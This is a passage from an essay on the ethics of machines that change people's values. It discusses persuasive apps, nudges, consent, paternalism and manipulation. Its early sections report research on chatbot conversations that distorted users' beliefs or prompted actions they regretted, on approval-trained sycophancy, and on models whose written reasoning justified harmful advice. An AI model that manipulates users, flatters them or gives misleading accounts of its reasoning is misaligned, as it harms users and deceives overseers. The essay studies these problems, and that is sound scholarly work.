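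Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming their belief that government agents were following them. The other two risks were each severe in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were far more common on personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked the AI to judge their partner and appeared to accept the labels it gave, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic".

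The researchers also found signs that the harm had occurred, with distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and actions against the user's values in about 1 in 5,600. Some people sent a message that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers found no demonstrably distorted value judgments in that week's sample, but their method could hardly have detected any because it relied on users saying in the same conversation that something had gone wrong. A user whose values had changed completely might have nothing to complain about.

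Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs.

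This is roughly what we would expect from the circularity argument. People who noticed that something was wrong withdrew their approval, while people who had come to believe what they were told continued to approve. But users who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Some may also have had good reason to defer, as patients do to doctors. The study measured opportunities for influence much better than lasting changes in users' values.

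Companies don't usually train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering ones. Picking the highest-scoring reply from as many as 32 barely changed how often replies were disempowering. Such a scoring model may do less damage than users' ratings would, but it offers little protection against disempowering replies.

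### Ways out of the circle

The most direct proposal is to judge the machine by the values its user had before it influenced her. This removes the reward for giving Ruth a taste for videos and then counting her enjoyment as a success. But the rule traps people like Bob, and it leaves open how far back to look. Ruth's values on Monday may come from an app she used last month. The rule is more plausible as a temporary safeguard than as a measure of what is good for her. For example, an app could wait to count her new enthusiasm for videos as a success until she had spent a few weeks without its suggestions.

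Another proposal is to require that people approve of a change both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues recount a version of this debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass that test, and suggests requiring approval before the nudge as well. Bob's conversion would not meet this requirement, since he dreads it beforehand. Piano lessons could meet it if we ask about the whole course, because a pupil may hate tonight's scales and still want to be able to play. But the requirement excludes changes that people resist at first and are later right to welcome, such as losing a prejudice.

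Approval after full disclosure sounds stronger, and it fits Colburn's point about covert influence. If a preference can survive only while the person doesn't know where it came from, telling her will expose it. Christman's test of whether she would have resisted the process had she attended to it works in a similar way. The timing of the disclosure matters a lot. If the app tells Ruth on the first evening that a week of its suggestions will probably make her care less about books, she can refuse while she still cares about them. If it tells her on the tenth evening, she may shrug, because she now rates reading at 2 and judges its loss accordingly.

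Full disclosure also requires someone to know what the system is doing. OpenAI did not realise how its update would behave until after the release, so it could not have warned anyone. Nor can users rely on the model's own explanation. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out private reasoning before replying, the models nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Whether or not this reasoning reflects what drives a model's behaviour, a user who received it as disclosure would be badly misled.

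The remaining approach is to limit how a machine may influence people, whatever values result. It might have to give true information, let people see that it is trying to influence them, let them stop, and avoid exploiting their distress. Its makers might also have to avoid training it on approval that it can manufacture. Bach lessons, therapy, and an app that suggested the piano to Ruth and told her why could all meet most of these conditions. This approach avoids the circle better than the other proposals because an outsider can check whether an app lied to Ruth without first deciding whether the old or the new Ruth is the better judge.

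Limits on process also have gaps. The booking experiment suggests that a system prevented from using one bad method may find another that is harder to name, so the list would need regular revision. A machine could also follow every rule on the list and still change people a great deal. Suppose Ruth's app openly recommends excellent videos, describes them accurately, and stops whenever she asks. After a year she may have given up reading anyway. Whether the app harmed her depends on how much reading was worth to her, which we can't learn from rules about process.

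## What could justify the values a machine promotes

We have to judge what reading was worth before we can say that Ruth lost something by giving it up, and people disagree about such judgments. A company that builds its own answer into a machine needs a reason for using that answer to steer other people. It might argue that its designers would accept the same influence themselves, that users would agree to the aim after an honest discussion, or that the aim is good for users or for other people.

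Suppose a designer named Nora is convinced that eating meat is wrong. She builds a meal planner that suggests dinners for the week, praises people who cook without meat, and sends them recipes around the time they usually shop. Tom uses it because he is bad at planning meals. He likes vegetables, but on Sundays he makes his late mother's lamb stew for his brothers, and every Friday the planner suggests beans instead. Nora follows her own advice and may be right about meat, but Tom could still ask what entitles her to influence what he cooks.

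### The designer's own consent

An early set of ethical rules for persuasive technology, from 1999, ends with a "golden principle" that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. The principle is useful for catching hypocrites. For example, makers of home finance software who take money to promote certain shares would presumably not want such software to manage their own pensions. A designer can also apply the test alone, before there are any users to consult.

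Nora passes the test easily, since she wishes someone had persuaded her to give up meat sooner. A designer who thinks everyone should pray each morning could also pass, and so could one who thinks prayer is a waste of time. The test also rules out some good machines. A designer who enjoys smoking and wants to be left in peace could not build Daniel's app, although Daniel wants one. The test shows how the designer feels about the aim, and we can infer how users feel from this only as far as they resemble her.

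The principle's proponents anticipated part of this objection. They admit that some people would consent to being persuaded to do things many others find objectionable, such as having an abortion, and answer that their other principles limit the harm. One of these forbids any outcome that would be unethical if it came about without the technology. But nobody can apply that rule to abortion without first deciding whether abortion is wrong, which is what people disagree about.

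They also discuss a doll that cries like a baby, meant to discourage teenagers from becoming parents. They expect that Americans might approve of it but that a culture that values early marriage and frequent childbirth would not, so they ask designers to take care when a product reaches another culture. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't address disagreements between people in the same culture, as Nora and Tom may be.

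The proponents draw support from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. The proponents adapt this idea to persuasion, arguing that someone who did not know whether she would persuade or be persuaded would want the persuasion to benefit both people.

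Rawls's veil also hides people's religion and their view of what makes a life good, so Nora could not know whether she would turn out to be a vegetarian. She would be unwise to let designers promote whatever they believe in, because she might end up with a planner from someone who thinks a proper dinner includes meat. She would more likely choose a rule that lets designers promote their values openly, to people who can refuse. That seems a better principle than the golden one, but it depends on what people with different values could all accept, and the designer's own consent no longer plays a special part.

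### Agreement in reasoned discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made that kind of agreement central to his ethics. He contrasts two ways of getting other people to act. In communicative action, people give each other reasons and try to reach a shared conclusion. In strategic action, a person does whatever will produce the behaviour he wants. Suppose one of Tom's brothers wants him to stop cooking lamb. If he tells Tom how farmers raise and slaughter lambs, and listens to what Tom says about their mother, he is acting communicatively, and he may end up changing his own mind. If he tells Tom that the butcher has closed down, he is acting strategically.

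Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel developed discourse ethics, which holds roughly that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion among equals. Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, explain what this requires of anyone who wants to change other people's values. Each side must be able to weigh and answer the other's reasons, nobody may use rank to block criticism, and either side may turn out to be the one who changes. Under discourse ethics, it is wrong to use one-way communication to change people's behaviour, because the person doing so no longer cares whether they agree. A road sign doesn't allow a reply either, but this objection doesn't apply to it because it only gives information.

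Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen* ("Moral Machines"), derives guidelines for designers from Habermas's theory. Habermas holds that anyone who communicates implicitly claims that the message is comprehensible, true, sincere and appropriate. Persuasive machines also convey messages. A flashing light in a car, for example, means "put on your seat belt". Spahn concludes that the same four claims apply to them:

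- Users must be able to understand the feedback. This can conflict with precision, since a driver needs a signal she can take in at a glance.
- The feedback must be true. An electricity meter should show what the household really uses, even if an exaggerated figure would persuade people to save more.
- The people behind the machine must be sincere. Users have to be able to trust that it is persuading them in their interest.
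- Persuasion must be the appropriate means, as opposed to leaving people alone or compelling them.

Spahn points out that anyone can check whether a figure in kilowatt-hours is true, but an animated character that says "Super! Keep it up!" is making a value judgment. Spahn asks what level of consumption counts as super, and who decides. The same questions arise whenever Nora's planner praises a pot of beans.

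Spahn also concedes that a theory of communication can't by itself settle when persuasion is appropriate. A government that wants to save energy could let people choose their own light bulbs, try to persuade them to buy efficient ones, or ban the old kind. Discourse ethicists would usually want people to use a rational process, such as lawmaking in a democratic parliament, to agree on when to use compulsion.

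Under Nickel and Spahn's "sincerity requirement", a persuasive machine must contribute to a moral value that the user accepts or would in principle accept. They base this on an analysis of trust. People who trust a washing machine expect it to wash, but those who trust a machine to advise them on how to behave expect something closer to what they expect of a person, including that it shares their values. Tom assumed that the planner was trying to give him good dinners, so he may feel let down when he learns of Nora's views, even if every recipe worked.

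Designers often try to meet the requirement by guessing in advance what users value. Nickel and Spahn find three disadvantages in this:

- The designer has to foresee how the value applies in every situation. Nora would have to think of the family in mourning, and of the anaemic user whose doctor has told her to eat red meat.
- Users have no way to answer. Even if Nora guesses correctly that Tom cares about animals, she can't tell how he would balance that against his mother's memory, and by not asking she fails to respect his judgment.
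- Users can't test whether the machine deserves their trust. We learn to trust people partly by telling them what we care about and seeing whether they adjust, and a machine with fixed values cannot adjust.

The words "would in principle accept" create a further problem because they refer to hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if informed and reasoning well. Nora thinks that anyone who knew enough about slaughterhouses and thought clearly would give up meat, so the ideal Tom she imagines will agree with her. Ronald Dworkin made a related complaint about Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Nora would do better to ask real people, including some who disagree with her. Spahn mentions research by Janet Davis on involving potential users in the design of persuasive technology, and notes that this costs more than ordinary design. Even if Nora did this,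 her trial group might include nobody like Tom.

As a remedy, Nickel and Spahn propose machines that adapt to their users. In his lecture, Spahn suggests that people should always be able to ignore the persuasive features or switch them off, and to set how often the machine reminds them and how persistent it is. Tom could then tell the planner to leave his Sundays alone. But Nickel and Spahn want the machine to adapt "while nonetheless striving to achieve the desired social value". Somebody has still chosen that value, so Tom can adjust how the planner promotes it but perhaps not whether the planner promotes it at all.

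Linder (2014), in *Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate?*, doubts that discourse ethics applies to most of these machines, because a discussion consists of reasons and arguments, and most persuasive machines offer neither. Tom can't refute the planner's praise, for example, because it isn't an argument. Linder thinks the approach suits only a few persuasive strategies. To apply it to the others, we would have to consider the designer's intentions and reasons, and doing so often conflicts with the purpose of persuading or manipulating people.

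A defender of discourse ethics could answer that this counts against the machines, not the theory. If a machine works only as long as nobody explains what it is for, Habermas's theory gives good grounds for rejecting it. The defender could also argue that the discussion can take place elsewhere. Tom might read Nora's arguments, decide to eat less meat, and ask for cheerful messages to keep him going. The messages would contain no reasons, but he would have accepted the aim because of her arguments. This works only if Nora tells him the aim before he starts.

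### Machines that can answer objections

When Linder wrote, people could seldom argue with their software. If Nora rebuilt the planner on a large language model, Tom could type that the stew is for his mother. The planner might then explain why it had suggested beans, agree that a recipe can't replace a family custom, and offer to find meatless dinners for the other six days. This would reduce all three disadvantages of guessing, since Nora would no longer have to foresee every household's circumstances, and Tom could object and see whether the planner adjusts.

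But in the kind of discussion Habermas describes, either side may be convinced, and Nora isn't taking part in this one. Even if Tom wins the argument, her instructions stay the same, so the planner will still suggest beans to the next person with a lamb stew. Under the published rules for GPT and Claude, her instructions would also generally outrank his.

A chatbot's arguments may also have little to do with why it recommends something. The chatbot that Vonschallen and colleagues tested would have argued just as readily for any of the options, so its arguing was strategic action that used reasons. A chatbot can fail in the opposite way by giving in too easily. If training on approval has taught the planner to agree with people, it will accept Tom's point about his mother, but it would also accept a claim that lambs feel no pain.

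Researchers have begun to apply Habermas's theory directly to language models. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) simulated discussions between models and people who hold an opinion, using conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They examined whether the models express purposes such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity much as people do. But a model could match people on all of these and still be acting strategically on someone's behalf, since con men also build trust and signal similarity.

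It matters more whether a good objection can reach someone with the authority to change the aim. Nora could have the planner ask users if it may pass on their objections. She could then read a monthly summary and publish what she changed in response and what she refused to change. Conversational AI makes this much easier, since software can sort thousands of complaints that no small company could read. Tom would then have some influence on the planner's values, though Nora would still make the final decision.

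### The user's own good

Nora could stop seeking Tom's agreement and argue that the planner is good for him, because beans contain much less saturated fat than lamb. This argument is paternalistic. An app that refused to let Elisa set a target below a healthy weight would need a paternalistic argument too.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. If Tom wants to lower his cholesterol and wrongly believes that eating lamb will help, a weak paternalist may steer him towards beans. Strong paternalists also interfere when they think the end itself is mistaken. If Tom knows that lamb is bad for his arteries but cares more about enjoying his Sunday stew, only a strong paternalist would keep pressing him to change his diet.

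Most defences of persuasive technology appeal to weak paternalism. Spahn says the paternalism in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* rests on the idea that people often lack the willpower to do what they already think is right, and so need help. The book's standard, "as judged by themselves", is meant to keep designers from choosing people's goals for them.

Some laws go further and take the choice away. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, notes that governments restrict drugs, ban poisonous food ingredients, and require seat belts rather than leaving the decision to people's moods. It uses these examples to ask whether consumers can bear the burden of deciding for themselves about their personal data. Few people object to a ban on poisonous ingredients, since almost nobody wants to eat them, but a seat-belt law also binds drivers who understand the risk and would rather take it.

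The German Ethics Council is more reluctant to accept coercion in professional care. It holds that carers should avoid using coercion to help people if at all possible, and that any coercion must respect the person and their self-determination. A suggestion about beans is far milder than restraining a patient, so it needs much less justification. But the planner can repeat the suggestion every Friday for years, and Nora does not have to defend it to a court or a parliament.

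The best objection to paternalism is that the paternalist may not be competent to judge what is good for someone else. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A nutritionist probably knows better than Tom what lamb does to his arteries, but Tom knows better what Sundays mean to his brothers. Neither has special training in deciding how much risk to Tom's heart a family custom is worth.

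Philosophers cannot settle this for Nora either, because they disagree about what welfare is. Some think it is pleasure, and others think it is getting what one wants. A third group thinks certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The Sunday stew could be good for her on all three accounts. But the planner counts only the harm, because it records grams of fat and not the company of her brothers.

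A defender of paternalism can reply that designers often don't need to know which theory of welfare is right. Elisa's disorder makes her miserable, frustrates much of what she wants, and could kill her, so it is bad for her on any plausible theory. A designer can therefore refuse a dangerously low target weight without choosing between theories. This reply works for grave harms, but it doesn't help Nora much, because reasonable people can disagree about whether Tom would be better off without his stew.

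Even a clear benefit does not justify every method. The 1999 rules consider a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. They reject it because she may stop trusting persuasive machines altogether if she discovers the error. Even if she kept trusting them, she could object that somebody had lied to her about her own body.

### The good of other people

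Nora is worried about lambs and the greenhouse gases from raising them, not about Tom's arteries. This changes the argument, because Tom's say over his own life counts for less when his choices harm others. Mill, who opposed interfering with people for their own good, accepted that society may interfere to prevent harm to others. An energy adviser or a hand-washing monitor has the same kind of justification.

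One approach derives a machine's values from an ideal of a good society. In *Ambient Persuasion for the Good Society*, Hofkirchner, Tscheligi and colleagues (2007) use the ideal of a "Global Sustainable Information Society" to assess persuasive technology built into people's surroundings. They contrast a strategy based mainly on negotiated persuasion with a more behaviouristic one. The ideal gives designers a direction, but people who favour sustainability can want very different things. Nora would include an end to livestock farming, which a shepherd who cares just as much about the land would leave out.

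Robot ethicists have discussed a more intimate case, a companion robot that nudges its owner to treat other people better. Suppose a father is absorbed in his phone while his daughter sits lonely across the room. The robot taps his arm to draw his attention to her. Proponents of such designs ask whether robots may deliberately make people more socially just, and they take their account of justice from Rawls. His principles protect everyone's basic liberties, require fair equality of opportunity, and allow inequalities of wealth and position only if these benefit the worst off.

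Those principles can't easily justify the tap on the arm. Rawls meant them for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economy, and denied that they apply directly to life inside a family. They don't settle how much of an evening a father owes his daughter. The proponents could reply, correctly, that nobody needs a theory of justice to see that a lonely child needs attention. But then the case for the robot depends on its judgment of this particular situation, which may be wrong. The father may be reading a message from the hospital, or the girl may be happily making up a story.

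The proponents consider three degrees of control for the owner. With an "opt in" design, the robot nudges only if the owner has asked it to. With "opt out", it nudges unless he turns the function off. With "no way out", he cannot turn it off. They also ask whether he should be aware of the nudging.

Concern for the daughter is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to the father. An opt-in robot would mostly reach parents who already worry about neglecting their children, and a child can't choose the setting for them. But a robot that parents couldn't opt out of would give its manufacturer a permanent presence in the home that we would hesitate to grant a social worker without a court order. For something as mild as a tap, letting the father opt out seems a fair compromise, provided he knows what the robot is doing. The tap may not achieve much, as the experiments on robots and cheating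 suggest.

### Political problems and private habits

Even when the good of society is the right aim, individual users can be the wrong people to pressure. In *Sustainably Unpersuaded* (2012), Brynjarsdóttir and colleagues argue that designers of persuasive technology narrow the idea of sustainability when they concentrate on what individual consumers do, and can turn a political problem into personal failings.

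The woman with the sheets can choose between 30 and 60 degrees, but not how the electricity company generates its power, and if she rents, she probably can't insulate the walls. The energy adviser comments only on the washing temperature, which she controls. After a year of its feedback, she might well think of emissions as something she causes by washing her sheets too hot. The company has some interest in her thinking so, because she will then ask less about its power stations. Similarly, Nora's planner gives Tom advice about his stew but doesn't address farm subsidies.

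Designers can fairly answer that small savings add up across millions of households, and that people can both save energy and campaign for new power stations. An adviser could help them campaign, for instance by showing how their electricity was generated and when the regulator is inviting comments. But whoever chooses a target behaviour also chooses who has to change, and engineers and marketing departments usually make that choice without asking anyone else.

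The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that the public should have a part in choosing the values a machine promotes. He observes that technologies shape what people do whether or not anyone intends this, so designers can't avoid influencing users by refusing to think about it. Spahn cites Verbeek's demand that designers try to predict the indirect and unintended effects of what they build. Verbeek thinks it is better to shape behaviour deliberately and openly than by accident. Critics worry that building morality into devices gives power to technical experts, and his answer is to make the decisions democratically.

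A parliament could debate whether meal planners should favour less meat, much as it debates taxes on sugar. If it decided that they should, Tom would have had a vote and could campaign to reverse the decision. If Nora decides according to her own conscience, he has neither option, however sincere she is. Democratic decisions have this advantage even when the majority is wrong.

Majorities can also be oppressive. A parliament of meat-eaters might require every meal planner to recommend lamb, and vegetarians would have good reason to object. Democratic approval therefore has to leave room for individual rights, including some freedom to ignore the machine. Approval is also difficult in practice, because no parliament can vote on every recipe and a planner with users in forty countries has no single public to consult. Legislatures could set the broad aims and limits and leave the details to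 panels that include users, though a panel appointed by the company may be reluctant to challenge it.

### Correct values and the right to promote them

Nora might set all this aside and say that eating meat is simply wrong. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and if the realists are right, hers could be one of those claims. Disagreement doesn't prove her wrong, just as disagreement about vaccines doesn't prove doctors wrong. But it should make her less confident, because many thoughtful people know the same facts about farming and have reached other conclusions.

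If the realists are wrong and there are no such truths, Nora may be spreading an attitude of her own, but that doesn't oblige her to stop. The claim that she ought to leave Tom alone is also a moral claim, so doubt about all morality weakens his complaint as much as her case.

Such doubts affect the four justifications to different degrees. They affect the golden principle least, because it requires only that designers be consistent, but for the same reason it cannot rule out a consistent fanatic. Discourse ethics depends on reasons being able to bring people to agreement. Spahn classes it with the rationalist theories, which hold that moral judgments must be based on reason. If Nora and Tom could reason perfectly and still disagree about lambs, there may be no ideal agreement for Nora to appeal to.

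An appeal to welfare is fairly safe when it concerns a dangerous illness, but much less so when it concerns a family custom. An appeal to the good of others also requires deciding who counts as "others". Most people would include the lonely daughter, but Nora and Tom disagree mostly about whether to include the lamb and how much weight to give it.

Even if Nora is right, a rationalist could object to how she gets results. Kant distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it, and Spahn describes a demanding form of rationalism on which an action is moral only if it is at least partly motivated by insight into why it is right. If Tom switches to beans because he likes the praise, he does the right thing without seeing why it is right. Nora could fairly answer that Tom's motive makes no difference to the lamb. But Tom may go back to lamb when the praise stops, and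 he has learned nothing that would help him with a question the planner doesn't cover, such as whether to buy a leather coat.

Spahn extends this worry to society, where people may come to rely on nudges and think for themselves less. But he also considers that machines that keep pointing out moral alternatives could make morality more visible in everyday life. He does not settle which is more likely, and the answer probably depends on whether the machines give reasons.

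Being right about what people should do also doesn't entitle someone to use any means to make them do it. If Tom's neighbour is right about lamb, she may say so, write a cookbook or open a vegetarian restaurant, but she may not let herself into his kitchen and swap the meat for beans. Similarly, a vegetarian restaurant doesn't wrong its customers by leaving lamb off the menu, because they can read the menu before they sit down. Nora could sell her planner as an aid for people who want to eat less meat, and Tom could then decide whether to use it. But even if she is right, she may not use the planner to covertly influence people who came for help with their shopping.

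The scale of a company's influence makes this more serious. A planner with a thousand users is one influence among many, and the users' friends and families will go on disagreeing with it. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users could change what a society thinks about meat before the society had discussed it. If the company were mistaken, fewer people would then be likely to notice. Even a correct value could be replaced later. If a meat producer bought Nora's company, it could keep the users, the praise and the Friday messages, and change only the recipes.

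## When an influence is voluntary

Even if Nora is right about meat, Tom can object to how her planner gets him to eat beans. If it tells him what lamb does to his arteries and he decides to eat less of it, the decision is his own. If it deletes the lamb recipes and tells him none exist, Nora has in effect decided for him. Most persuasive machines do something in between, such as praising the user or putting one option at the top of the list.

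### Two conditions from medical ethics

In the 2012 paper on voluntariness, Smids gives designers a way to assess such cases. A user changes voluntarily if and only if she acts intentionally and is substantially free from controlling influences.

They come from medical ethics, where *The concept of voluntary consent* (Nelson et al., 2011) proposed them for judging whether a patient has agreed voluntarily. In Smids's example, someone who goes to the fridge because she wants a beer acts intentionally. If her roommate blocks the fridge and won't move, he controls what she does, so her going without beer isn't voluntary.

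An older account, by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, had a third condition for acting autonomously, which was that people understand what they are doing (as summarised in *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART*, an article on egg donation). Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, treats information as a separate requirement of valid consent. On that view, a patient who was not told about the risks of an operation could agree to it voluntarily, but her consent would not be valid.

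Nelson and colleagues reject authenticity as a condition, so people can act voluntarily on desires that aren't truly their own. Elisa, the young woman with exercise bulimia, opens her calorie counter intentionally, and nobody forces or tricks her, so she may be acting voluntarily even if she would reject her wish to lose weight once she saw where it came from. But Nelson and colleagues also recognise internal controlling influences, such as addiction and some mental illnesses, and an eating disorder might be one of them. Smids sets internal influences aside because a machine influences people from outside, but admits that they matter for health apps, which often serve people who struggle with self-control.

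*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues that the usual test of voluntariness handles social circumstances badly. People's circumstances can make them feel pressured into a choice, such as joining a clinical trial, without destroying their capacity for self-control. Someone who follows every suggestion from a budgeting app because she is afraid of losing her flat might meet both of Smids's conditions, since neither the app nor its maker is threatening her. We might still hesitate to call her obedience voluntary.

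The word "substantially" is also vague. Nelson and colleagues hold that control comes in degrees, but they don't say how much control makes a response no longer voluntary. Smids regrets this and says only that the more a system coerces or manipulates its users, the less voluntary their response is. A designer can use this to judge which of two versions leaves users' responses more voluntary, but not whether those responses are voluntary enough.

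The condition that an action be intentional needs to be loosened somewhat. Nelson and colleagues say that people act intentionally when they act according to a plan. Taken strictly, this would make much of ordinary life involuntary, because people do so many things automatically. Smids gives the example of a commuter who cycles to the station, checks in for the train and checks out again with hardly a thought. Smids counts each step as intentional because it serves a general intention to get to work.

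One could conclude instead that people act voluntarily less often than they think, a possibility Smids raises in a footnote. The looser reading seems more useful for judging machines, because hardly any reminder or dashboard light would pass the test on the strict reading, so we could no longer use it to tell harmful systems from harmless ones.

### A seat-belt alarm

A driver who fastens her seat belt to stop an endless alarm acts intentionally. Smids still calls the alarm coercive, because its pressure produced the driver's intention. The noise has forced her if she holds out for a while and then gives in, while buckling up beforehand to avoid the noise is a response to a credible threat.

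The claim about force draws on research by Muraven and Baumeister (2000), who argued that self-control uses up a limited resource. If so, a machine that never tires could wear down even strong-willed people. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing this effect, so it supports the claim only weakly. But the argument may hold without it, because a loud enough noise can be unbearable whether or not willpower runs out.

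It is debatable whether "coercion" is the right word. A toddler who whines for sweets until his father gives in uses much the same method, and few people would call that coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, mention a theory of manipulation as pressure, which makes refusing harder but not so hard as to amount to coercion. That may describe the alarm better. Both descriptions imply some control over the driver, so they differ mainly in how much.

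A machine that takes an option away is easier to classify. *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (Brey, 2006) describes a United States federal law that, for a short time in the mid-1970s, required carmakers to build cars that would not start until people had fastened their seat belts. The owner of such a car could not drive unbelted, whereas the alarm only makes doing so unpleasant. At the other extreme, a driver who always means to wear her belt forgets it one day, hears one beep and buckles up. The alarm has only reminded her, as a friend in the passenger seat would have.

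Smids worries most about machines that combine persistence with knowledge of the user. In 2010, Kaptein and Eckles described "persuasion profiles", which record what kinds of influence work on a particular person. The most powerful machine Smids can imagine would use its user's profile to keep trying to persuade her, anywhere and at any time, and she could not turn it off. Smids therefore recommends an off switch, which also lets people choose where they are willing to be persuaded. Daniel might accept messages about smoking at the pub but not at his desk.

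### A default setting

Suppose a washing machine starts at 30 degrees unless the user picks another temperature. A woman in a hurry loads some towels and presses start. The display shows the temperature, and she could change it with one more press, so nobody is coercing her.

She intends to wash the towels, but she may not intend to wash them at 30 degrees. She does if she glanced at the display and thought 30 would do. If she assumed the machine would start at 60, as her old one did, she presses the button intentionally but doesn't intentionally choose a cool wash. On Smids's looser reading, her general goals matter too. The cool wash fits her intentions if she wants to save energy, but not if she has just used the towels to clean up after a sick child.

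Philosophers who write about nudges have looked for a test that covers defaults. Kiener finds that the debate has moved towards three conditions, each of which has several versions:

- The nudge must be easy to resist. This can mean that resisting takes no unusual willpower, or that it takes no special psychological skill.
- It must be transparent. People might need to know about each nudge, about the general practice of nudging, or about the intention behind it.
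- It must be compatible with rationality. Most writers mean that people should reach their decision by a fairly reliable process, and not just happen to end up with a sensible result.

The washing machine does well on resistance as long as the temperature button is on the front. If the maker hides the setting three menus deep, changing it takes patience and knowledge that some users lack. The machine does less well on transparency, because the display shows the temperature but not that an electricity company paid for the default. It may do worst on rationality, because even if the woman gets a good wash, she may get it only because she didn't bother to change the setting.

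Susser and colleagues would ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They think nutrition labels are fine because labels help people slow down and decide. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, since it relies on a bias that customers don't notice, but they add that it might still be justified.

The washing machine is somewhere between the label and the cafeteria. The maker has to pick some starting temperature, and people would stick with a default of 60 out of the same inertia. But the machine could ask each new owner to choose a usual temperature and start there from then on. The woman with the towels would then at least be relying on her own earlier decision.

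### Light that works below attention

Jaap Ham and Cees Midden asked people to set a thermostat to stay comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Some participants saw their energy use as numbers, and others saw it as coloured light on a wall, green for low use and red for high. According to Smids, the people with the light used the least energy, and the light seems to have influenced them without much conscious thought.

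Smids argues that this need not be manipulative, because the participants knew what the colours meant and what the light was for. They could notice the light at any moment, think about it, and decide that they would rather be warm. The light also passes the test in Smids's earlier thesis, since it leaves people able to weigh the reasons.

Subliminal feedback is not a voluntary influence. In a 2011 experiment by Ruijten, Midden and Ham, researchers gave people, without their noticing, the goal of performing well, and these people then did better with subliminal feedback than with none. They were not conscious of the goal or the feedback, so they had no chance to reconsider either.

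The verdict on the coloured light is less certain than the contrast suggests, because the researchers had given the participants the goal of saving energy. If red light made a man who cared only about comfort turn the heating down, it would have moved him against his will. If it had no effect on him, that would suggest that the light works through people's own goals, in which case those who do respond are acting intentionally in Smids's loose sense. Smids calls for research on how much the effect depends on people sharing the goal of saving energy.

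Even a shared goal might not be enough to make an influence voluntary. If a wall turns red when energy use is high, a woman who wants to save energy might turn the heating down only because the red makes her uneasy. Her behaviour would then match her goal without being explained by it. Researchers could check this by swapping the colours, so that red meant low use. If she still turned the heating down whenever the wall went red, she would be responding to the colour rather than its meaning.

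### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

People disagree about the light partly because they disagree about manipulation. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Their definition distinguishes manipulation from coercion, since a robber wants his victim to see the gun. It also fits the common experience of feeling "played" when we find out we were manipulated.

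Susser and colleagues think information technology is especially good at this, because it collects evidence of people's weaknesses. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described how the company could detect when teenagers were feeling "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertising. If it had, a teenager who saw an advertisement for diet pills on a bad evening could not have known why it appeared then.

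Some influences seem manipulative even when everyone can see them. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives several examples, including one by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. In one of Klenk's own examples, an online marketer named Zaire starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She is an expert in this kind of targeting and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children.

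Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. In their view, once Janice sees what her father is doing, his guilt-tripping becomes another thing for her to consider, and strictly speaking he has not manipulated her. This reply is reasonable for Janice, who can think that her father always does this and go anyway, but it is less convincing for Zaire, who understands the influence better than almost anyone and finds that this doesn't help much.

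Klenk also objects that the covert account makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. A car salesman tells a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in that car. If the buyer sees through this, the covert account implies that no manipulation has taken place, although the salesman did just what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that governments that accept this account will try to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

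On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference", because manipulators can plan with great care. He also no longer requires a human intention. A video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching, and how it picks the next video doesn't depend on whether they have reason to watch it. Klenk counts this as manipulation even if no engineer meant to manipulate anyone.

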